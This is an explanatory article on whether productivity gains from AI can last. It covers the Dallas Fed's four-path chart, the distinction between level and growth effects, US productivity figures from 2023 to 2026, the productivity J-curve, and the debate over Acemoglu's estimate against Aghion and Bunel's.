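# Whether productivity gains from AI can last if AI systems become much more capable

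## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools already let many people do parts of their jobs faster, such as writing code and answering customers. Economists disagree about how much this will raise an economy's output and how long any rise will last. The second question is harder to answer if AI systems keep improving until they can do most of what people do. In that case, some economists and technologists expect economic growth far faster than any on record. Others expect human work to lose most of its value, or fear a catastrophe that no one survives.

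Wynne and Derr show several of these outcomes on one chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published in June 2025. Both work in the research department of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, but they did not write on the bank's behalf. The chart follows US gross domestic product (GDP) per person from 1870 to 2024, then splits into four lines that run to 2050.

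One line continues the old trend of about 1.9 percent growth a year, which held through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. Wynne and Derr treat AI here as the latest in a long run of inventions that keep the old rate going. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of work by the economist Charles Jones, suggests that the economy may have needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, AI could greatly improve living standards without ever raising the growth rate.

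Another line adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade. Wynne and Derr call this path "more reasonable" than the extremes. They took the number from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range of 0.3 to 3.0 points, which has a median of 1.5. By 2050 the difference is a few thousand dollars per person, "not trivial but not earth shattering either". Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts the difference at roughly $2,900.

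The remaining two lines, which made the chart famous, both start from the technological singularity, the idea that AI will at some point surpass human intelligence and set off rapid, unpredictable change. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends, and GDP per person shoots up. In the other, machines turn on people and GDP per person drops to zero. Wynne and Derr see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either, though they note that scientists in the field take extinction seriously enough to call for guidelines on AI development.

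Neither of the chart's extreme lines rests on a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet, as Richey points out in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, and Wynne and Derr themselves label both hypothetical. Thornhill therefore uses the wrong word in *Who's right about AI*, a Financial Times column, in remarking how rare it is for a central bank to "model" the economic impact of human extinction. Richey, a political scientist, also thinks a central bank should not print such lines at all, because its authority makes them more credible. That seems too severe, since the article tells its readers to discount them. A worse fault is that the chart has nothing between an extra 0.3 points and infinity. It omits even Goldman's median, and most of the serious argument is about outcomes in that range. The chart also has nothing between the old trend and extinction. It leaves out a case raised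 by Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, whom Moneywise quotes, in which AI proves "a damp squib" and the investment bubble around it deflates.

### Three meanings of "sustained"

People who ask whether AI's gains can be sustained may be asking any of three things.

They may mean that growth stays higher, with output continuing to rise faster than it used to rather than jumping once. Central bankers use the word this way. In a speech on productivity and interest rates, Alberto Musalem (2026), the president of the St. Louis Fed, said the US data were so far inconclusive on whether the country has entered a period of sustained higher productivity growth.

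They may mean that people keep receiving the gains. Output can grow rapidly while the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, shrinks. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15 percent a year. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, notes that unemployment in that scenario reaches 12 percent overall and 18 percent among cognitive workers. Growth that fast would easily pass the first test, but people might not keep receiving the gains.

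Or they may mean that no catastrophe wipes the gains out. Growth estimates usually assume this. RAND, a US research organization, compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where autonomous AI can replace them entirely. It found that annual GDP growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the Agent World. This figure is an upper bound on the benefit because the comparison assumes that developers have made the autonomous systems safe and aligned, meaning that the systems pursue the aims people intend. RAND calls safe, aligned systems of this kind unproven.

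AI's economic gains and its dangers can grow at different rates. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks AI cannot yet do, which he calls weak links, limit the economic gains even when AI does other tasks well. But an attacker has to break only one link to do harm. An AI that is superhuman at software and nothing else might add modestly to GDP and still help an attacker bring down the financial system.

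### Productivity, levels and growth

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all measured inputs combined, including capital as well as labor, so its growth is the part of output growth that increases in those inputs don't explain. *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives an example in which the two measures differ. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so his labor productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so Alice and Bob have the same TFP. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50 percent higher than Bob's, perhaps because of better scheduling or training.

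For a whole economy, BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology* links the two measures in a sum:

labor productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labor's share × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

If capital's share of income is 40 percent and firms buy enough servers to raise capital per hour worked by 5 percent in a year, labor productivity rises by 2 percent, even if firms use capital and labor no more efficiently than before. An investment boom in data centers can therefore raise output per hour for a while with no change in total factor productivity (TFP). Output per hour also rises when hours fall faster than output.

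For the first meaning of "sustained", the most important distinction is between a level effect, a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect, a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, illustrate it with three older inventions. The light bulb made workplaces brighter and safer, and productivity grew faster while firms were installing it. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed higher but growth fell back to its old rate. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it prompted further inventions. Factories no longer had to arrange their machines around belts running from a central engine, so owners redesigned the buildings, and each redesign brought a small level effect of its own. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, and an invention of that sort can keep productivity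 growth higher for as long as it continues to do so.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They find this encouraging for the level of productivity but are more guarded about its growth, which depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology. Wynne and Derr are similarly cautious. They see early evidence for at least a persistent rise in the level, but faster growth only if AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

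The two effects are hard to tell apart while they are happening. Suppose a technology will make the economy 10 percent more productive once everyone uses it, with no further gains after that. If it spreads evenly over ten years, it adds about one percentage point to annual growth, and an observer five years in could easily mistake this for permanently faster growth. If it takes thirty years, it adds about 0.3 points a year and might pass unnoticed. The "reasonable" line on the Dallas chart is a level effect. Ten years at an extra 0.3 points leave GDP per person about 3 percent above the old trend, and after that it grows at the same rate as the trend.

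Whether productivity gains last matters to central banks because it affects how they should set interest rates. In the standard framework that Musalem sets out, a short-lived rise in productivity growth mostly cuts firms' costs, so inflation falls and the central bank can cut rates. A persistent rise leads households and firms to expect higher incomes, so they borrow and invest more now, and the bank may have to raise rates.

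Two more terms concern AI itself. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms and households. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities rise, how fast the technology diffuses, and how large the productivity gains are in the sectors it reaches. A growth forecast needs all three, and arguments about AI often go wrong by treating evidence about capabilities as if it settled the other two. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

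### What a growth rate commits one to

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). These rates are hard to judge intuitively because growth compounds. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies.

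An economy that grows at an annual rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size. To double in 15 years, it must grow by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent, a year. To grow tenfold in the same time, it must grow by 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6 percent, a year.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
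| 10 percent | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30 percent | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Growth of 4 or 5 percent a year would double American incomes in about 14 to 18 years, though it is modest compared with technologists' forecasts. "Explosive growth" usually means roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. These rates are near the bottom of the table.

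The calculations also assume that the higher growth rate starts at once. Moll and Imas point out that it won't, and each slow year at the start raises the rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent a year.

### Who holds what

*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk Magazine, 2026) reports that the two sides stay far apart even with incentives to find common ground. The labels "technologists" and "economists" are a little crude, since plenty of people hold the view associated with the other group. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts people by what they expect to happen to work.

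The alarmed group expects AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. Tawil puts Korinek in this group, along with the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The patient group, which includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects the same kind of change to take several decades or longer. The excited group thinks AI will create more work for people than it removes. Some of its members, like the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to bring this about. Others, like the economist David Autor, think it is possible but depends on how societies choose to use the technology.

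The camps disagree on two questions. The first is how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably. The alarmed say within five to ten years, the patient say later, and the excited disagree among themselves. Tawil's evidence is mixed. On GDPval, an OpenAI test built from professional tasks that take people seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4 as good as or better than human professionals 83 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best system scored 4.17 percent. Both scores date from March 2026 and models have improved since, so the gap between them is more informative than either score. Success on bounded tasks did not carry over to long, messy ones. The patient add that a system that is right 99 percent of the time may still need a person to check all of its work, which can take nearly as long as doing it.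 Adoption is also slow. Factories, for example, took more than forty years to reorganize around electricity.

The other question is how many new jobs will appear. People excited about AI argue that cheaper services raise demand, that people spend what they save on other things, and that new kinds of business open up. People alarmed by it reply that AI may take over the new tasks too. Both sides can cite precedents. Finnish firms that bought automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 percent, largely by making new products, while industrial robots in the United States reduced local employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. Much depends on whether people want more of something when it gets cheaper. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless. Demand for food was limited, so farm employment collapsed as farms became more productive.

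Tawil's map is about work, so it bears mainly on whether people keep receiving the gains. It doesn't cover catastrophe, and a person's camp is a poor guide to their views on growth. One person can also give different answers for the three meanings of "sustained," as Amodei does. He has said that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year and that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Moneywise also lists him among the signers of a 2023 statement that treats extinction from AI as a global priority.

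The camps could also be right at different times. Tawil suggests that the patient may be right at first, while adoption is slow, until a research breakthrough removes the bottlenecks and what the alarmed fear or the excited hope for suddenly happens. Several years of modest, steady gains would be as consistent with this sequence as with gains that stay modest permanently.

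## US productivity figures from 2023 to 2026

Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since about 2023 than it did in the 2010s. Many people credit AI because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Federal Reserve economists who reviewed the evidence in 2026 think AI explains little of the faster growth so far, and there are good reasons to agree with them. The implications for the next ten years are much less clear.

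### The latest figures

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labor productivity in US businesses outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew 4.9 percent and hours worked did not change. The bureau had first estimated productivity growth at 3.6 percent.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
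|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6 percent |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9 percent |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent |
| Current business cycle, from late 2019 | 2.3 percent |
| Previous business cycle, late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 percent |
| Since 1947 | 2.2 percent |

The 4.9 percent figure is the least informative one here. It is an annualized rate, which shows how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output per hour rose about 1.2 percent in the quarter. The first estimate implied 0.9 percent, so a correction of 0.3 percent to the level of productivity was enough to turn a good quarter into an exceptional one. Nearly all of the correction came from output, after the government raised its estimate of the quarter's GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (Mutikani 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity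 revised sharply higher*, Reuters). Productivity had grown at a rate of only 2.1 percent in the second quarter, and the four-quarter figure implies that growth averaged about 1.3 percent in the two quarters before that.

The change over four quarters is steadier, but it also gets revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 2.1 percent, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and later raised the figure to 2.4. Averages over a business cycle are better still, but the current cycle is unfinished and includes the pandemic, when measured productivity shot up and then fell back. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, August 2026) that this swing was mostly spurious because it reflected which businesses were running and how hard they used their workers and equipment. He therefore measures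 from mid-2022 and gets growth of about 2.2 percent a year, against 1.5 percent in the 2010s. The pickup is real, but it only brings growth back to its average since 1947, and growth was close to 3 percent a year in the computer boom of 1995 to 2004.

Even several years of strong productivity growth can be hard to interpret. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, with random variation from quarter to quarter. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance that the US is in a high-growth period based on labor productivity, and 21 percent based on TFP. The paper also runs the model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The probabilities were rising, but the model could not yet confirm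 a boom. Economists at the time knew even less, because they had only the unrevised figures.

The same Bureau of Labor Statistics release also bears on whether people keep receiving the gains. The labor share was 52.7 percent of output, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over four quarters, hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent. These figures do not show that AI is the cause. The labor share falls almost automatically in a quarter when output jumps and pay does not keep up, and a later downward revision to output could reverse some of the fall.

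### How much of the rise is due to AI

Output per hour rises when technology improves, but also when firms buy more equipment or run it harder. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) separates these causes for the business sector from early 2023 to mid-2026, when output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year. More capital and heavier use of labor and equipment account for 1.3 points of that growth, almost double their contribution from 2005 to 2022. Total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how efficiently firms turn inputs into output, grew 0.7 percent a year, up from 0.5 percent in the earlier period but far below the 2 percent of the computer boom. If AI had already made firms much more efficient, TFP growth should have risen by more than 0.2 points.

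Firms' heavy buying of servers came too late for AI to have started the acceleration through the capital part. *Productivity and Employment*, a Money and Banking commentary on Federal Reserve policy, shows that output per hour picked up after 2023, while the contribution of AI-related investment to GDP growth jumped only after 2024, reaching about one percentage point by early 2026.

The broadest review so far is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board. They assembled evidence on data center investment, adoption and prices, and surveyed other research on jobs and productivity. They conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find small and mixed effects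 on jobs, with some sign of an impact on people early in their careers. The clearest effects are on investment and prices. Demand from data centers has raised the prices of memory chips and other parts, and these increases, along with higher software prices, have pushed up headline inflation.

Carollo and colleagues published in November but did most of the analysis in June, before the third-quarter surge. That probably matters little, because data from a single quarter are noisy. They think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, so their finding is about timing. Pethokoukis (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, interprets the finding the same way in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*. He calls it unsurprising and expects AI's contribution to come later.

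The timing of the acceleration makes AI unlikely to be its only cause, and Syverson suggests that the burst of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic may have contributed. But he points out that AI could have begun to drive the growth as those effects faded, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

He therefore also compares sectors, because if AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have accelerated most in the sectors that use it most. He calculates each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's own growth by its share of all hours worked. For example, a sector with a tenth of all hours and 3 percent growth contributes 0.3 percentage points. He then subtracts each sector's contribution in 2007–19 from its contribution in 2019–25, and compares the difference with the share of the sector's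 firms that reported using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, giving larger employers more weight.

The correlation between a sector's AI use and its productivity speedup is positive but weak enough to be due to chance. It is weak largely because of retail, which sped up a great deal while using little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it does not fit is statistically dangerous. His later period also starts in 2019, so about half of it came before ChatGPT, and chatbots cannot explain why finance or software sped up in 2020.

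Two other comparisons are less encouraging. Looking only at 2024 and 2025, Li finds that professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sort industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. The most exposed group has faster productivity growth, but all three groups have kept to fairly steady trends. A widening gap between the groups would be early evidence of an AI effect, though older differences between the industries might explain part of the gap.

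The best evidence on the other side comes from the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with the sector's average of 7.7 percent since 2010 and 2.2 percent in the whole economy. But the sector has only 1.8 percent of employment. The extra six points of growth add roughly 0.1 point to the national rate if sectors are weighted by hours, as Syverson does. Weighting by output would give a few tenths of a point, because each worker in the sector produces about four times the national average. Some of the surge may come from selling AI instead of using it. The sector includes data centers, which need few staff, and Carollo and colleagues note that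 AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

Other attempts to measure AI's effect on productivity have given equally mixed results. The US national accounts do not record AI separately, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, had to infer its effect from industry data. They find in their main model that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust when they change an assumption about timing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy, but a productivity gain of about 30 percent in two uses of AI.

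### How far firms have adopted AI

Limited use of AI could explain why it has produced large gains in particular uses but almost none in total productivity. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, from November, found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

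The share of working time that involves AI matters more for productivity than the share of firms that use it, since a company that uses AI to draft one newsletter a month counts as an adopter. Money and Banking cites a study that put the share of US work hours assisted by AI at between 1.3 and 5.4 percent in late 2024, and experts expect about 18 percent by 2030. Even large time savings on a few percent of hours would be hard to detect in national statistics.

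*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at US firms and calls AI adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives say AI has made their firms more productive, but the measured gains are smaller than they perceive. They may be overrating a tool they have paid for, or the benefits may not yet appear in their firms' accounts.

Soto and colleagues give a more mundane reason why gains on tasks may not produce equal gains for a firm. Experiments usually measure the speed of one task, such as writing code. If the code then waits two weeks for a security review, a programmer who writes it 10 percent faster does not make the firm 10 percent more productive. Forecasts built from task studies, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a small gain over ten years, depend heavily on the size of this problem.

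### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

Economists have faced this puzzle before. In a 1987 book review that Money and Banking quotes, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The mismatch between the visible spread of computers and the lack of measured productivity gains became known as the Solow paradox. US productivity growth rose sharply about eight years after the review.

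Electricity took about four decades to transform productivity in factories. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), a letter from the San Francisco Fed, the bank's president, Mary Daly, gives a parallel timeline for AI, with a question mark where the transformation of productivity would go.

Part of the delay is real, since people need time to learn what a new technology is good for, but part of it may be a measurement error. Syverson and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock worked out how this error arises and call it the productivity J-curve. To get much out of a general-purpose technology, a firm has to retrain staff, redesign its procedures and often reorganize. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later, but most accounting systems record only the cost. If a firm pays employees to build an office, for example, statisticians count the office as output, but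 they don't count a redesign of the company that the same employees are paid to do.

A hypothetical company uses 100 units of labor and equipment a year and sells 100 units of output. In years 2 and 3 it diverts 10 units of input to preparing for AI, and sales drop to 90. Measured productivity (output divided by input) falls to 0.90. But the diverted input has produced something worth 10 units a year, valued at cost, so true output is still 100 and true productivity is still 1.00.

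In year 4 the preparation is complete and all 100 units go back to ordinary production. The company sells 108, so measured productivity is 1.08. This time the figure is too high, because the new procedures are an input that isn't counted in the statistics. If they contribute as much as 5 more units of labor and equipment, true productivity is 108 divided by 105, or 1.03.

| Year | Inputs counted | Output sold | Measured productivity | True productivity |
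|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 108 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

In this example, measured total factor productivity (TFP) dips and then climbs above where it began, roughly tracing a J on a graph. It falls 10 percent and then jumps 20 percent, when the real change was a 3 percent rise. Output per hour would show the same dip and exaggerated jump, but its level in year 4 would be correct because that measure leaves out capital.

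For earlier technologies, Syverson and his coauthors found that the understatement could last well over a decade and that the total error could exceed 10 percent. Syverson thinks it is too early to know where AI is on the curve.

The J-curve is sound accounting, but it is an awkward argument to rely on because it can be used to explain away almost any result. Weak productivity growth might mean that AI does little, or that firms are investing heavily in ways that go unrecorded. Telling which is true would require measuring the hidden investment directly. Evidence on adoption suggests that there may not be much of it yet, since a firm whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help has probably not reorganized around AI. The J-curve is also a reason for caution about a later boom in the figures, which would partly be the delayed return on investments that firms had already made.

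### Whether organizations set the pace

If productivity gains are slow because organizations take time to reorganize, better AI may not speed them up much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research group to study such bottlenecks. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by progress in capabilities.

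Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the obstacles to its effects seriously. They want to do both. People who do only the first, including, they say, many heads of AI companies, expect superintelligence to sweep the obstacles away. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, relates their example from medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone redesigns them. The argument develops *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies because they use the term to include technologies with enormous effects.

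The histories of electricity and computers, along with the AI adoption figures, suggest that productivity gains from new technology arrive slowly. But in all of these cases, the technology was a tool that people had to learn to use. AI might come to replace the person who uses the tool, and replacements can spread much faster. An illustrator may take years to master new drawing software, so her output will rise gradually. A client who decides that an image generator is good enough can stop commissioning her immediately, because the client has no new skill to learn or workflow to redesign. If AI could take over a whole job, including the emails, meetings and unusual cases, an employer could fit it into the existing organization much like a new hire. Where established firms were slow, new ones could start with AI workers and take their customers.

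The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only real disagreement left is whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can, including managing other AIs. That goes too far, because even a perfect artificial worker would have to wait for the results of a clinical trial, since it takes time to see what a drug does to patients. Courts, regulators and customers would also have to accept its work. Still, the reply weakens the argument from history. The slow spread of AI between 2023 and 2026 is mostly evidence about assistants, and is a poor guide to how quickly firms would adopt a system that needed no operator. Much then depends on what share of the obstacles are in the worker's own job, which surely differs between translation and building power stations.

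### Why the figures fit both a modest and an extreme future

According to Money and Banking, the usual indicators probably won't show which path the economy is on until years from now. Economists in one survey expected similar unemployment in 2030 whether AI progressed slowly or rapidly. An increase in what the economy can produce may also look at first like a boom in demand, since firms build data centers before they get much out of them. And estimates of the economy's capacity can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. From 2002 to 2014, every real-time estimate of the gap between US output and its potential was too pessimistic.

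The current totals can rule out little about how AI's contribution to productivity will grow. Suppose AI added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in 2026, which would fit the finding that its effects are small. If it adds 0.1 points every year, output after a decade is about 1 percent higher than it would have been. If its contribution instead doubles every year, it reaches 0.4 points in 2028. The gap between the two paths that year is 0.3 points, no bigger than the latest revision to the four-quarter figure. On the doubling path, the contribution reaches 1.6 points in 2030, about as much as a strong technology boom has added in the past, and 12.8 points in 2033.

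The productivity figures give no reason to expect that doubling, so predicting it requires other evidence, such as how fast AI's abilities are growing and how much of people's work they cover. The small effect in 2026 is equally poor evidence against it. The share of work hours that AI assists, and the gap in productivity growth between sectors exposed to AI and the rest, should show sooner than the national total whether the doubling is happening.

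## Acemoglu's estimate of a small gain over ten years

Some economists forecast AI's contribution to productivity by estimating which tasks AI can do, how much it saves on each, and what the savings add up to. The best-known cautious forecast of this kind comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.66 percent over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to detect in official productivity statistics.

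Acemoglu's arithmetic is correct, but his inputs are based on the AI of about 2023, and his formula could not have produced explosive growth whatever numbers he used.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu uses a task model, which treats production as a long list of tasks that people or machines do. To get from single tasks to the whole economy, he relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task accounts for a share s of GDP, and its cost falls by a small fraction c, then:

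rise in TFP ≈ s × c

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of all costs and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. Firms save 0.5 percent of their total costs, so they can produce about 0.5 percent more with the same resources. If several tasks get cheaper, the gains add up.

The theorem is useful because it doesn't require knowing how bookkeeping fits together with firms' other work. Firms may respond to the lower price by doing more bookkeeping or by rearranging other work around it. For a small change, these responses add almost nothing to the gain, provided that markets work well and firms were already spending their money where it did the most good.

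Acemoglu breaks each of the formula's two factors into a product of two numbers. The share of GDP that AI affects is the share of tasks AI could speed up, times the fraction of those tasks where using it would be profitable. The average cost saving is the saving on labor, times labor's share of the cost, since the tasks also use equipment and buildings that AI does not make cheaper.

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × saving on labor × labor's share of cost

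### Where his numbers come from

The exposed share, 19.9 percent of GDP, comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted work as exposed if a language model could significantly reduce the time it takes. The profitable share, 23 percent, comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied only computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They found that at current costs US firms would gain from using it in that share of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies their figure to AI in general. He multiplies the two shares to estimate that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years.

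The saving on labor, 27 percent, is the average from two experiments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) followed a US customer service firm as it gradually gave its staff an AI assistant for online chats, and found that they became 14 percent more productive. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing tasks and found a gain of 40 percent from ChatGPT. The 14 percent is extra output per hour while the 40 percent is a cut in time, but converting one into the other barely changes the average. Labor's share of the cost is 53.5 percent. The product is:

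0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

The abstract of Acemoglu's first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives a different estimate, 0.71 percent. The draft seems to have used a labor share of 57 percent, which accounts for the difference. Acemoglu argues in the same abstract that even 0.71 percent is probably too high, because the experiments cover tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he lowers the gain to about 0.55 percent, a figure he still stood by in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, 2026). The matching rise in GDP is larger, at 1 to 1.5 percent, because firms also invest in more capital.

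### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses different numbers in the same formula and gets a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, has an online tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, that shows the two calculations side by side and lets readers enter their own values. In the last column below, one of Acemoglu's inputs changes at a time and the others stay the same.

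| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 19.9 percent | 60 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Profitable share | 23 percent | 50 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Saving on labor | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 0.7 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | |

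The estimates differ by a factor of ten because the changes to the inputs multiply (3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07 is a little over 10). No single change makes the estimate large.

The exposed share makes the most difference, and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of it is their least supported. Their 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of at tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this is not a share of GDP, and the two studies they cite that rated tasks directly found exposure of 18.5 and 19.9 percent. AI can probably do more now than those raters expected in 2023, but that would be a reason to rate the tasks again rather than to use the 60 percent figure.

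Aghion and Bunel make a much stronger case about the share of exposed tasks in which using AI is profitable. By keeping that share at 23 percent, Acemoglu assumes that AI will be no cheaper to use in ten years than it was at the start. Svanberg and colleagues themselves projected that if costs fell by 22 percent a year, which matches one estimate of the trend in computing costs, using AI would be profitable in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, it would be profitable in about 80 percent.

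To estimate the saving, Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because he thought the task was too narrow. They also use a higher figure for customer service, where the gain had grown to about 25 percent after three months. The average across all three experiments is 40 percent.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, so Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range. As a check, they also considered what would happen if AI matched earlier technologies. Electricity raised productivity growth in Europe by about 1.3 points a year in the 1920s, and computers raised it in the United States by about 0.8 points from the mid-1990s, a range they also presented to newspaper readers in *Ignore the doomsayers*. Growth later fell back in both cases, and they expect the same with AI once every firm has adopted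 it. Even their larger number describes a one-time rise in the level of productivity, spread over about ten years.

Acemoglu's estimate is an outlier even among economists who, like him, build up from tasks. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* allows for the speed of adoption and the links between industries, and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 US industries and get up to 0.9 points. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 points using records of how people use its Claude models. The Anthropic figure is the least reliable, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at and because the company sells the product.

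### Eight percent less time per year of progress

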